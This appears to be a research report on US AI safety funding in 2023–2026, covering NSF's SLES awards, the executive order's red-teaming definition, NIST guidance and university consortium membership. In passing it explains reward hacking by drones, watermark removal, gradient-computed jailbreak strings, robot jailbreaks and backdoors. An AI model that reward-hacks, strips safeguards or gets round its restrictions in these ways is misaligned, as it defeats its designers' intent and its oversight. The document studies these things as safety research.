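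If NSF kept to its own limits, at least three of the eleven awards were the larger Synergy awards, which required an experiment on an actual system. Eleven Foundation awards at the $800,000 limit would cost $8.8 million, and replacing one with a Synergy award adds at most $700,000, so it takes at least three replacements to reach the actual total of $10.9 million, which was slightly more than NSF had planned. Mallon (2023) reported in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that Pennsylvania won one award of each kind.

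"Safety" usually meant preventing accidents. Augusta University's description of its project with Nebraska, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, defines it as protection from "accidental failures", such as collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. That definition would have been familiar to Assured Autonomy's engineers.

### The second round

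Proposals for the second round were due on January 16, 2024. The best guide to that round's winners is the ASSET Center's agenda for the February 2025 workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, which was also the program's investigators' meeting. It lists short talks by 21 SLES investigators. Nine of the talks match no project from the first round, so they probably come from the second, which may have had other winners too. Award records, university announcements or the investigators' own slides link six of the nine to SLES awards.

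| Institutions | Subject | Main type of method |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell, Georgia Tech | Learning with and without a model of the system | Control |
| Southern California | Teams of drones, vehicles or robots | Control and verification |
| Purdue, George Mason | Driving software in near-collisions | Software testing and repair |
| New Hampshire | Robots that help older people at home | Learning from demonstrations |
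| Utah | Learning what people want, with guarantees | Reward learning |
| Oregon State | Matching an agent's behavior to human norms | Refining specifications |
| Illinois | Monitoring and certifying foundation models | Generative models |
| Illinois | Neural networks for data about connections | Robustness to disturbance and shift |
| Ohio State | Long-term safety where people and AI interact | Human-AI interaction |

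Only the first three closely resemble the control and verification projects that dominated the first round. Two of the others are about making a system behave as people want, a subject the call barely mentioned. Titles are weak evidence, but they suggest that NSF's reviewers were willing to interpret "safe" broadly.

The three awards with known amounts were fairly small. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports $800,000 for the Illinois project on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many uses. The project on connected data also received $800,000. Brown, who leads the Utah project, lists an award of $439,425.

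### Data-enabled Simplex

The engineers extended older methods. The Illinois and South Carolina project, for example, built on the simplex architecture, which ordinarily backs up a learned controller with a simple verified one that may do nothing but brake. *DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025) instead gives the vehicle two complete driving systems, each with its own perception, planning and control.

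The high-performance system uses data from every sensor and relies heavily on learning. The high-assurance system uses only the sensors that the engineers consider reliable. A safety monitor estimates how far the learned components can be trusted, and a switching rule determines which system is in control. The high-performance system keeps collecting data and learning after it loses control, so it may recover and regain it.

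The two planners treat uncertainty differently. The high-performance planner uses chance constraints, which allow a small, stated probability of breaking a limit. If it is allowed to come too close to an obstacle 1 percent of the time, and its position error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a meter, it has to leave a margin of about 1.16 meters. The high-assurance planner prepares for the worst disturbance the engineers consider possible. If the position error could be as large as 2 meters, it leaves a margin of 2 meters. It will therefore take slower or longer routes, so the vehicle should use it only when necessary.

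The switch happens near the edge of a "safety tube", which the engineers calculate in advance. A tube is a region around the planned path that the vehicle will not leave as long as the disturbances stay within known limits. In a simple case, the controller leaves a fraction a of the vehicle's error uncorrected at each step, and wind adds up to W more. The error at the next step is then at most

a × (current error) + W

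If the current error is no more than W/(1 − a), the next one won't be either, so that is the radius of the tube. With a at 0.8 and W at 10 centimeters, the radius is 50 centimeters, and the vehicle won't hit an obstacle 80 centimeters from the path. But if the wind is twice as strong as the engineers assumed, the radius is one meter, and the vehicle could hit the obstacle even though the mathematics is correct.

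Hovakimyan had spent years on one remedy for this, her L1 adaptive control, which quickly estimates and counteracts an unexpected disturbance, in effect making W smaller. Tucker, who wrote the University of Illinois's announcement of the award, describes the SLES project as building on that work. The project also connects to a center where Hovakimyan studies learning systems that the Federal Aviation Administration could certify for drones. The South Carolina partner is a former member of her laboratory. The award thus paid an established group to do new research within its field, extending its own methods to learned components.

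Perception is the hardest part to guarantee. Even a perfect backup controller will fly into a cable that its sensors missed. The project tries to reduce this risk by having the backup's perception system output uncertainty estimates, but these don't prove that it has detected every obstacle.

By February 2025, 16 months after NSF announced the award, Hovakimyan and colleagues had listed seven papers as published or accepted. Several dealt with components of the design, such as tuning a controller, flying a four-rotor drone in strong wind, and correcting overconfident three-dimensional maps. The paper on safety tubes, the idea that gave the award its title, was still "in preparation", and the guarantee at the center of the proposal had not yet appeared in print. This was not obviously late, because the team had planned to reach experiments with electric cars and drones only by the third year.

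### Unfamiliar data

The Wisconsin project is closer to ordinary research on distribution shift. It aims to detect data outside the normal range once a model is in use "in the wild", where nobody controls its inputs.

A model's own confidence is a poor alarm. Suppose a network sorts road users into three classes. For a clear photograph of a pedestrian, its raw outputs are 9, 1 and 1, and for a strange blur they are 4, −4 and −4. Networks normally turn such outputs into probabilities using only the differences between them. The differences are the same in both cases, so the network reports 99.9 percent confidence both times. One common remedy is to use a score that also reflects the size of the outputs f₁ to f₃:

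S = log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + e^f₃)

S is about 9 for the pedestrian and 4 for the blur. If nearly all training images score above 7, the system can flag the blur. But some unfamiliar images also produce large outputs, so the score is not conclusive.

This kind of research fit the call, but of the first-round projects, Wisconsin's is the one a machine-learning group could most easily have proposed without the program.

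One of the second-round projects at Illinois is a clearer case of robustness research in a safety program. In *NetSafe*, Tong and He (2025) study graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected things, such as bank accounts linked by transfers. They define safety as assurance of performance against "hazards", meaning outside disturbances and changes in the data. This is almost exactly what robustness means in machine learning. Their earlier work included adversarial training for graphs, and their project summary uses the four headings that NSF required. Adams (2024), in *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*, calls the award an "AI-Safety program grant".

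The group's first results include a method called Matcha, for models that meet a network with a different pattern of connections. Suppose a bank's model looks for fraud. It gives each account a signal of +1 if the account itself looks fraudulent and −1 if it looks honest, and then adds in the average signal of the accounts it deals with:

z = γ₀ × (own signal) + γ₁ × (neighbors' average)

In the training data, 90 percent of an account's neighbors are of its own kind, so a fraudulent account's neighbors average 0.8. If γ₀ and γ₁ are both 0.5, fraudulent accounts score 0.9 and honest ones −0.9, and the model can easily tell them apart. Then the fraudsters start dealing mostly with honest customers, and only 20 percent of an account's neighbors are of its own kind. A fraudulent account's neighbors now average −0.6, and the two groups score 0.2 and −0.2. With a little noise in the data, the groups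 overlap. Tong and He report proving that changes in connections mix the classes in this way, while changes in the accounts' own features have a different effect. They found that most existing methods for adapting a model, which researchers had designed for images and similar data, fail when connections change.

Matcha adjusts the weights γ while the model is in use. In the example, changing γ₁ to −0.5 moves the scores to 0.8 and −0.8, because the model now treats honest-looking neighbors as a warning sign. The bank does not have to label any new accounts for this. Matcha groups the accounts by the model's current predictions and looks for weights that minimize

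L = (spread within groups) / (spread within groups + spread between groups)

With 100 accounts, half of each kind, and random noise with a variance of 0.04 per account, both spreads are 4 before the change, so L is 0.5. Afterward the spread between groups is 64 and L is about 0.06. A low L means the groups are well separated, but the groupings may still be wrong. If most of the model's initial predictions are wrong, the method could increase the model's confidence in those errors.

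Matcha improved existing adaptation methods on synthetic and real data. Its stated goal is to maximize classification accuracy on the new network, which is narrower than the end-to-end safety NSF had asked for. A bank, for example, also needs to know what happens after the model flags an account and how many honest customers lose access to their money. Tong and He planned case studies on financial fraud and power systems, which could answer some of these questions.

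### Teams of robots and mistaken goals

Lindemann (2025), at the University of Southern California, addresses in *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems* how safety becomes harder to ensure as the number of agents grows. If each of 50 drones has a 99 percent chance of completing a flight safely, and their failures are independent, the chance that all 50 do so is about 61 percent. Drones that share information don't fail independently, and an engineer who doesn't know how their failures are related can guarantee only a 50 percent chance. Lindemann lists such dependencies among the main difficulties and considers unfamiliar situations more likely and more severe in groups.

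Exact verification isn't feasible for systems of this size. The project would verify a simpler model and then measure statistically how far the real system departs from it. For example, engineers might prove that the drones in the model always stay at least 3 meters apart. They might then find from trials, with 95 percent confidence, that the real distance on a new flight will fall short of the model's prediction by no more than 1.2 meters. The real drones would then stay at least 1.8 meters apart with the same confidence, as long as conditions resemble those in the trials.

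Lindemann also wants to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, drones might gain one point for each hectare they search for wildfires and lose 10 for each near-miss. A near-miss that lets them search 11 more hectares raises their score, so they may learn to fly dangerously fast. Lindemann proposes to calculate the reward from a formal specification instead. For the rule "always stay at least 2 meters apart", a common score is the smallest separation during the flight minus 2 meters. One near-miss makes that score negative, however much ground the drones cover. This method works only for rules that somebody thought to write down, but it has control engineers working on a problem that people worried about advanced AI also consider central.

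Brown (2025), in *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, goes further and presents the Utah project under the heading "The Alignment Problem". The problem is how to get AI systems to do what people actually want when human instructions are messy. One cautious approach is to consider several possible accounts of what a person wants. Suppose a robot assigns a 90 percent chance that its owner cares only about speed and a 10 percent chance that the owner also cares about a vase in the way. The fast route is worth 10 points in the first case and −20 in the second, for an average of 7. A careful route is worth 6 in both. A robot that maximizes the average takes the fast route and may break the vase, while one that must do acceptably with 95 percent confidence takes the careful route.

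Brown defines robustness as acceptable behavior under uncertainty and in unusual circumstances. This is nearly the same as alignment, since what counts as "acceptable" depends on what people want. The project is the clearest example of SLES funding something other than conventional engineering, although it is one of the smallest known awards.

### Generative models

Researchers at UCLA and Illinois set out to verify the output of systems that generate sequences, such as sentences. In its summary, NSF promises fewer unexpected failures, less bias and discrimination, systems aligned with human values, and more public trust. The narrower technical task is to state a constraint and then either prove that the model will satisfy it or force the model to do so.

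Proof is difficult because each word a model generates becomes part of the input for the next. A model that chooses from 50,000 words can produce about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 words. No method can check them one at a time, and methods that consider many at once tend to give very imprecise answers for large models. Simple rules are easier to enforce. Software can, for instance, stop a model from completing a string of digits that looks like a bank card number, but nobody has a formula for whether advice is misleading.

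The project has a clear background in robustness research. Cho-Jui Hsieh of UCLA has long studied adversarial attacks and titled the team's talk in Pennsylvania "Formal and Empirical Robustness of Sequential Generative Models", although the award's title refers to "Safety Constraints". NSF had excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, but a team could still win an award by applying the skills developed in that research to verification.

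The Harvard project was meant to provide mathematical assurance that generative systems would not stray from their intended behavior. Hanlin Zhang's talk for the project was titled "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking". A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies text as AI-generated, and a strong watermark is one that can't be removed without lowering the text's quality.

A simple watermark divides words into two secret lists and makes the model favor one of them. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would come from the favored list, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a count of 140 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But someone can remove the watermark by repeatedly replacing words and phrases, keeping every change that reads equally well, until the count drifts back toward 100. They need to be able to recognize good text, but they don't need to know the secret lists.

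A result like this is valuable because it gives regulators and companies a reason not to rely too heavily on one safeguard. It also involves an adversary, since removing a watermark is a deliberate act. NSF's investigators evidently studied attackers in some of their work despite the exclusion in its call, though a talk at a project meeting may not describe work that the award paid for.

### Where the investigators came from

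*Science of Safe AI*, the report of the Pennsylvania meeting, observes that most SLES investigators came from control theory and related fields. At least four people who worked on SLES projects also appear in CPS-VO's list of awards from NSF's older program on cyber-physical systems: Madhur Behl of Virginia, Weiming Xiang of Augusta, Andreas Malikopoulos of Cornell and Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech. NSF award numbers normally begin with the fiscal year of the proposal, and by that measure each of the four had a project dating from between 2020 and 2022, before the SLES call. Behl's was called "Safe and Agile Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems".

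The same list includes a Northeastern University project with a 2020 number, titled "Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems". NSF gave its new program in 2023 the same name without the word "Cyberphysical". NSF could have taken the phrase from DARPA's Assured Autonomy, but the Northeastern title makes it more likely that the phrase came through NSF's own grantees.

The direct overlap with Assured Autonomy is harder to measure, and no count of shared investigators appears to exist. Pennsylvania and Berkeley, which both worked on DARPA's demonstrations, took part in three of the 11 first-round SLES projects between them, but the two programs may have funded different researchers at each university. Vanderbilt also worked on the demonstrations, and its DARPA team included Taylor Johnson, according to *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues.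 Johnson presented a poster on verifying neural networks at the Pennsylvania meeting but is not known to have held an SLES award. The two programs drew on the same community, even if few individuals moved from one to the other.

The continuity in methods is clearer. In slides for the Pennsylvania meeting, Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis proposed a monitor for unsafe behavior and a learning method guaranteed to converge within a time chosen in advance. They planned experiments with robotic cars in a scaled-down city, and an Assured Autonomy team could have proposed much the same project. At Purdue, Tianyi Zhang's project on finding and repairing faults in driving software belongs to software engineering, which had its own long tradition of safety work.

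The money may still have changed the research. Simplex architectures are old, but one with two complete perception systems is harder to build and more useful. The awards probably let engineers study learned components that they would otherwise have avoided or left to others. They are not evidence that many researchers moved from adversarial attacks into safety. NSF had ruled out the most direct route for such a move, and only a few of the known projects, chiefly those on generative models and graphs, look like the work of researchers who moved by another route.

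### Three kinds of safety

The Pennsylvania meeting brought these engineers together with researchers in machine-learning theory and language models. Participants soon found that they had no shared definition of safety, and they sorted the definitions they used into three kinds.

Safety of system states means that a system stays out of bad conditions, such as a drone hitting the ceiling or a car exceeding the speed limit. Some participants included broader goals in this category, such as avoiding catastrophic failures. Safety against adversaries means that a system withstands deliberate interference. Safety for people depends on how a system affects its users and whether they can understand it. Participants argued that a model should count as unsafe if it gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. For instance, a medical model might recognize a disease from the label of the hospital that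 took the scan, and then fail at another hospital.

Most first-round SLES projects studied system states. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, had often equated safety with "robustness to input perturbations", including attacks on vision systems and prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. They used the terms this way in their own field, regardless of what NSF's call covered.

Participants also thought that stronger guarantees do not always make systems safer. Some worried that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make a system so cautious that it became more dangerous. For example, a car that brakes hard for every shadow is more likely to be hit from behind.

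The working group on attacks and defenses focused on language models, robots and AI agents that use other software. It thought researchers had neglected poisoned training data for such systems, including backdoors in robots. Posters at the meeting covered jailbreaking robots controlled by language models, and certified defenses against changes to a small part of an input. None of the people presenting these posters gave any of the SLES investigators' talks, so much of the expertise on attacks seems to have come from guests.

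The report called for a research program that would unite these communities, and argued that government should fund it because companies find it hard to make money from safety. Many participants would have been natural applicants, so they had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is reasonable. The report called the 2023 and 2024 competitions the "first two iterations" of the call, which suggests that a third seemed possible, but there appears to have been none. The call had only two deadlines, the federal grant listing gave February 15, 2024, as its archive date, and NSF now marks the program as archived.

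## How did the 2023 executive order's red-teaming language reach research calls?

The order's red-teaming language mostly did not reach research calls. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, defined red-teaming so loosely that much robustness research would qualify. But researchers encountered the term mainly in a NIST request for advice, which offered no funding. The call for proposals that followed most directly from the order offered university groups time on supercomputers. Its theme, "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", came from the order's title, and the call did not mention red-teaming.

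### The definition, part by part

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". "Structured" presumably means that somebody plans the tests and records the results, so a customer who happens to find a flaw, such as a chatbot's bad advice, is not red-teaming.

The testing is "often in a controlled environment", such as a copy of the model that no customers use, so a successful attack hurts nobody. It is also often done "in collaboration with developers of AI", who can give testers early access or a version without the usual safeguards. Dedicated "red teams" do most of the testing, using adversarial methods.

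The definition gives four examples of what testers might find. Harmful or discriminatory outputs would include a hiring tool's ranking of women below equally qualified men. Unforeseen or undesirable behavior would include an agent deleting files when asked to tidy a folder. The other two are limitations, such as unreliable arithmetic, and risks from misuse, such as helping a burglar disable an alarm.

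Only the opening phrase of the definition sets a requirement. The words "often", "most often" and "such as" qualify the rest, so a test could count as red-teaming without a controlled environment, the developer's help or an adversary.

### Older red teams and robustness experiments

The term *red-teaming* is much older than the order. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, traces the AI version to military and cybersecurity practice. In a security exercise, the red team plays a realistic attacker. If a hospital hires a red team to reach its patient records, the team might trick a receptionist into revealing a password or break in through an outdated server. The team picks its own route, so the exercise tests the staff as well as the software.

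Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra compared the two meanings in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*. They pointed out that Biden's definition was not limited to security and did not require adversarial attacks, calling it an "umbrella term for potentially many kinds of tests". They also criticized the order for ignoring independent researchers. The law gives some protection to good-faith searches for security flaws, but it was unclear whether this covered probing a chatbot for discriminatory answers. This matters to universities because their researchers often test companies' models without being invited to.

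A typical robustness experiment leaves the tester much less freedom. Alparslan and Kim (2021), in *ATRAS*, trained networks with different numbers of layers and nodes on small photographs and handwritten digits. They attacked every network with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, and reported accuracy before the attack, after it, and after adversarial training. In such experiments the attacker has a fixed budget, ε, which limits how far each number in the image can move. The quantity of interest is

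robust accuracy = (images that no change within ε can make the model misclassify) / (all test images)

Any single attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. If 6,000 of 10,000 images survive one attack and a second attack breaks 1,500 of those, the limit falls from 60 to 45 percent.

Red-teaming results are harder to turn into a rate. Suppose testers make 2,000 attempts to get break-in instructions from a chatbot and succeed 12 times. They have proved that the flaw exists, but not that the chatbot fails 0.6 percent of the time, because they chose requests that seemed likely to work. A result of zero successes would also be hard to interpret. If the 2,000 attempts were random, it would imply with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below about 0.15 percent, but that limit would not apply to an attacker with a new idea, whose attempts are not random.

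| | Security red team | Red-teaming under the order | Robustness experiment with a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | An organization, including its staff | An AI system | Usually a single model |
| Methods | Anything a realistic attacker might do, within agreed rules | Any structured testing, usually adversarial | Chosen attacks that stay within ε |
| Flaws sought | A way to reach a particular goal | Harmful outputs, undesirable behavior, limitations, risks from misuse | Wrong answers on altered inputs |
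| Usual result | An account of how the team got in | No set format | Accuracy before and after the attack |

### What a robustness group could claim

Alparslan and Kim could have called their attacks red-teaming under the order's definition, because they ran structured tests in a controlled setting and used adversarial methods to find flaws. A group that tested a car's vision model in fog could also have used the term, since the definition does not require an adversary. Neither group would have had to change its experiments to do so.

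The order's definition of red-teaming does not cover everything robustness groups do. Adversarial training removes flaws instead of finding them, and the order treats such work separately, as "mitigations". A proof that no change within ε will fool a network also falls outside the definition, because it shows that one kind of flaw is absent. A researcher who runs a single known attack and counts wrong labels can't claim to be looking for "unforeseen" behavior, because the experiment can detect only the failure it was designed to count.

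The order's main testing provisions were about "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of parameters and could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by evading human control through deception. A group with a small image classifier therefore could not claim to be studying the systems that most concerned Biden. Companies developing dual-use foundation models had to report their red-team results to the government. Until NIST wrote guidance, the reports had to cover any tests the company had run on four dangers: helping with biological weapons, discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

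Researchers who had already moved from images to language models had a much better claim to be doing red-teaming. In July 2023, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University and their colleagues published a way to compute strings of text that make chatbots ignore their restrictions. The method uses gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do, but it produces the harmful outputs that red teams look for. The paper came out three months before the executive order, so the order can't have prompted it.

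### NIST's questions and answers

Biden gave NIST 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to establish guidelines for red-teaming. NIST also had to work with the Department of Energy and NSF to make testing environments available. In a request for information dated December 21, 2023, NIST (2023) asked what red-teaming could and could not find, who should be on a team, whether small organizations could afford it, and whether to test models, whole systems or deployments. NIST also asked about "threat models", the descriptions of what an attacker wants, knows and can do that robustness researchers were used to writing.

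Responses to NIST's request for information could run to 25 pages and were due by February 2, 2024. Respondents might influence the guidelines but would not receive a grant. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology put red-teaming first among the six topics in its *Comment on NIST RFI Related to the Executive Order Concerning Artificial Intelligence*.

Carnegie Mellon held a workshop that February in response to the order, and Kolter and Fredrikson both took part. In Carnegie Mellon's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Hoda Heidari describes her group's analysis of six red-teaming exercises in the technology industry. The companies often had broad goals, such as uncovering "harmful" behavior, which could encourage testers to focus on whatever was easiest to explore. The testers were experts in some exercises, members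 of the public in others, and other language models in still others. Companies often did not explain how they had fixed the problems.

Heidari proposed that, before starting, organizers specify the system under test, the threat model, the vulnerability they were looking for and the criteria for success. Good robustness papers already do this. Heidari also wanted to know whether testers had the resources of a realistic attacker, who could verify the findings and whether anyone would work on fixes. Robustness papers cover these questions less consistently, so researchers would often have had to add to their experiments to meet the proposal.

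The participants did not settle what "red-teaming" meant. The panel of researchers that Kolter moderated asked whether it had to be adversarial or could simply look for flaws. The white paper describes the order's definition as testing "using adversarial methods" and omits the qualifier "most often".

In June 2024, a timeline from NIST (2024) still listed red-teaming guidelines among the work due by July 26. NIST released five products that day, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, but none was a general red-teaming manual. The closest was a draft guide to preventing the misuse of powerful models. NIST's page tracking the order grouped the red-teaming task with two others, on benchmarks and testing environments, and listed the same outputs for all three. The misuse guide was still an initial public draft in the list NIST (2025) showed around January 2025.

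One of the five products, Dioptra, was robustness software. Much like Armory, the testbed from DARPA's GARD program, it lets a user choose attacks on a model and measures how much they reduce its performance. DARPA had not described GARD to applicants as safety research, but NIST presented Dioptra as a response to a specific clause of an order on safe AI. Dioptra is a clear example of robustness work appearing under the order's heading, but it was the government's own work.

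### The call for computing time

University researchers could get more tangible help from the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which gives them access to computers, data and models. Biden told NSF to launch it within 90 days, and NSF did so on January 24, 2024, four days early. A federal task force had begun planning the resource in 2021 and delivered its final report in January 2023, according to Dillon (2024), in *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals*.

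The first call, from the NAIRR Pilot, favored projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and listed five research aims. The first was "testing, evaluating, verifying, and validating AI systems", which could include red-teaming. Another was "reducing the vulnerability of models to families of adversarial attacks". The last was to assure that a model "aligns with societal values and obeys safety guarantees". Of the other two, one concerned accuracy and bias, and the other concerned interpretability and privacy.

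The call put defenses against attackers under a heading that began with "safe". NSF had excluded such defenses from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) less than a year earlier. A group that had worked on GARD could now propose much the same research to an NSF-led program, and it would fit the call's theme.

The wording affected an applicant's chances because "alignment with the thematic focus" was the first of six review criteria. Applicants had to explain how their work contributed to that focus, but a paragraph could satisfy the requirement. The whole description could be no longer than three pages, projects could last no more than six months, and the call did not require anything like SLES's plan for showing that a complete system was safe.

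NSF's bulletin said the agency would also "secondarily consider" proposals on health care, the environment, education and other uses of AI, with a deadline of March 1, 2024. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) shows that the winners included projects on the safety and security of language models, but also on mapping permafrost, identifying agricultural pests and building a model for aquatic science. Twenty-seven projects received time on NSF-funded systems and eight on systems supported by the Energy Department.

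Some universities described their awards in the government's terms. Drexel University (2024) announced that its researchers would help advance "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, said Chinmay Hegde's team would edit models that handle both images and text to make them conform to "specified safety constraints, societal values, and intended operating behaviors". This wording is close to the call's last aim. But the editing method is a specific technical project, and it is unclear from the announcement whether Hegde had planned it before reading the call.

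Hegde's team received 50,000 hours of processor time. Even if each processor ran throughout at 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly the peak for hardware of that generation, the total would be 5.4 × 10²² operations. The order's interim reporting rule applied to most models only if their training used more than 10²⁶ operations, over 1,800 times as many. An award of this size could help academics test or modify a large model built by others, but not train one of the models that companies had to report.

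The second call dropped the safety theme. It opened on May 6, 2024, and invited "projects related to advancing AI research", according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page. A robustness group could still apply, but it no longer had to explain how its work related to safety.

Advice from universities to their own faculty is harder to find. In an article for the San Diego Supercomputer Center, Dillon told researchers that early requests "should be aimed at, but are not limited to" the five aims, and listed them almost word for word. No university research office or Washington adviser appears to have gone further by telling faculty in a public memo to align their proposals with the order. Such advice may have circulated privately, but there is no good evidence that it did.

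### Grants that used the new terms

In September 2024, NIST announced $6 million for a center at Carnegie Mellon, four times the maximum for a single SLES award. According to the grant description in HigherGov's *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center*, the researchers would build a suite of attacks on language models and develop measures of robustness that better reflected attacks "in practical scenarios". The work was expected to produce better ways to "engineer safe AI systems". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo used the order's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" when announcing the award, according to NIST.

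The center's website, Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Measurement Science & Engineering (AIMSEC)*, goes further in combining the vocabularies, listing red-teaming as a phase of testing in which experts stress-test a model "to evaluate robustness". Someone who had studied adversarial attacks for years would recognize the work whether it was called red-teaming or robustness evaluation.

The order was probably not the main reason for the grant. NIST (2024) explained that the money came through its existing program for measurement research, and the university had been working with the agency before Biden signed the order. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU and NIST Team To Manage AI Risk* describes a joint effort in July 2023 to put NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks into practice. The order may still have made the center more attractive to fund or affected how officials described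 it.

The word "red-teaming" appears in the title of a July 2024 Energy Department award, which HigherGov lists as *Red-teaming and evaluating foundation models for safety, trust, and effective artificial intelligence*. The award paid $199,797 for nine months of work, but it went to a Virginia company under a small-business program.

No call for university research from NSF, DARPA or an intelligence agency is known to have repeated the order's definition. Military agencies had less reason to use it, because Biden excluded AI in national security systems from the red-teaming guidelines. The team of attackers that DARPA planned for its SABER program in 2025 was a red team in the older sense of the term.

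### Why the order could not have shaped the first SLES awards

NSF announced the first SLES awards on October 31, 2023, the day after Biden signed the order. NSF had published the call eight months earlier, and the winners had submitted their proposals by May 26, so the order could have affected at most the timing or wording of the announcement.

Proposals for the second round were due on January 16, 2024, 78 days after the order. Those applicants could have cited the order or chosen a subject with it in mind, but they were answering the same call, and reviewers still had to judge the four sections that NSF had specified in February 2023. The second round included an Illinois project on monitoring and certifying foundation models, which fits the order's concerns. It fits equally well with the general interest in ChatGPT, which had been public for more than a year by then.

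The White House had also promoted red-teaming before the order. In August 2023, it endorsed a public exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference, where participants tried to make language models break their rules. The mention of red-teaming in a second-round proposal could therefore have come from that event, from AI companies or from other researchers.

### Instructions without money

The order had no research budget. The Federal Register text makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", meaning money from Congress. Biden directed NSF to establish at least four new AI research institutes within 540 days, in addition to the 25 it was already funding, but NSF would have had to pay for them from its own budget. The NAIRR pilot likewise relied on existing federal computers and contributions from companies and other partners.

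Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended its instructions to agencies, including the one for NSF to create the four institutes by April 22, 2025, though NSF could still create institutes under its own authority. Companies no longer had to report red-team results under the order, although the Defense Production Act, on which Biden had based that requirement, remained in force. Three days later Trump signed a new order that gave officials 180 days to produce an AI action plan, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

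The revocation did not cancel grants or withdraw research tools. NIST's guidance had always been voluntary, and anyone who had downloaded Dioptra could keep using it. When NIST updated its Dioptra announcement on February 6, 2025, it kept the statement that the software responded to Biden's order. The Carnegie Mellon grant had its own terms and an end date of October 2026. SLES had never depended on the order, and NSF could run the NAIRR pilot without it.

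Trump returned to testing in June 2026, when he signed an order on federal review of new models. The order came after Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, one of the four dangers in Biden's interim reporting rule. Biden had made reporting compulsory, but according to Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the new reviews depend on companies' voluntary cooperation.

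## What did universities gain by joining the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium?

Universities that joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) gained a place in NIST's discussions about how to test AI and a chance to tell the public that they worked on AI safety. They received no research money. It is hard to tell whether they influenced any standards, because no consortium document naming its academic contributors appears to be public. On the available evidence, membership was mainly a credential, and the government could change what it stood for. By October 2026, NIST had dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and was asking for help with measuring "super intelligence".

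### How an organization joined

NIST invited members in the Federal Register on November 2, 2023, three days after President Biden signed the executive order on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST asked each organization for a letter describing its intended role, its expertise, and the products, data or other capabilities it would use. Applicants did not have to propose a research project. NIST estimates that the current form takes about five minutes to complete, while applicants to NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) program could write up to 15 pages.

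The 2023 notice listed 17 kinds of expertise, including AI safety, red-teaming, fairness, psychometrics and economic analysis. Robustness was not among them, but a group that attacked image classifiers could have offered its skills under safety, red-teaming or testing.

Organizations had 75 days to apply, and more than 600 did, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*. The consortium had more than 200 members when the Commerce Department launched it on February 8, 2024, and it later grew to more than 280.

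Some universities presented their selection as a judgment of merit. Texas A&M University's *Making AI Safer* said that AISIC chose members for their ability to deliver the necessary research. But NIST had said in its notice that it would select organizations with complete letters on a "first come, first served" basis. NIST may still have checked applicants' expertise, and most applicants were not members at the launch. Even so, membership did not require winning a competitive peer review, and some members may have got in simply by sending their letters early.

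### What members signed

Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside organization work together. The law NIST cited as its authority lets the laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money. NIST did not mention a membership fee in its notice.

Members could still incur costs because NIST expected them to contribute expertise, models, data, computing infrastructure or space for workshops. A professor who spent four hours a month on the consortium would need another source of funds for that time. In return, NIST promised to work with members but did not guarantee that it would use what they submitted.

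The current terms also restrict who can take part. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members must list every participant in their agreement, including people who help informally or briefly. A professor who wants a new doctoral student to run an experiment for the consortium must wait for NIST to return a signed amendment.

A member could receive NIST money outside the consortium. Carnegie Mellon, for example, was one of the first members and later won the $6 million grant for its AI measurement center. Membership may have improved the university's standing with NIST, but they were already working together.

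### Which universities joined

The NIST list of inaugural members includes 22 whole universities or colleges, such as Cornell, Princeton and Scripps College. Another 14 entries are individual schools, institutes or laboratories at 12 other universities. These include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Purdue's Governance and Responsible AI Lab and two research groups at the University at Buffalo. The total is 34 universities and colleges, not counting Baylor College of Medicine and the Atlanta University Center Consortium, which represents several institutions.

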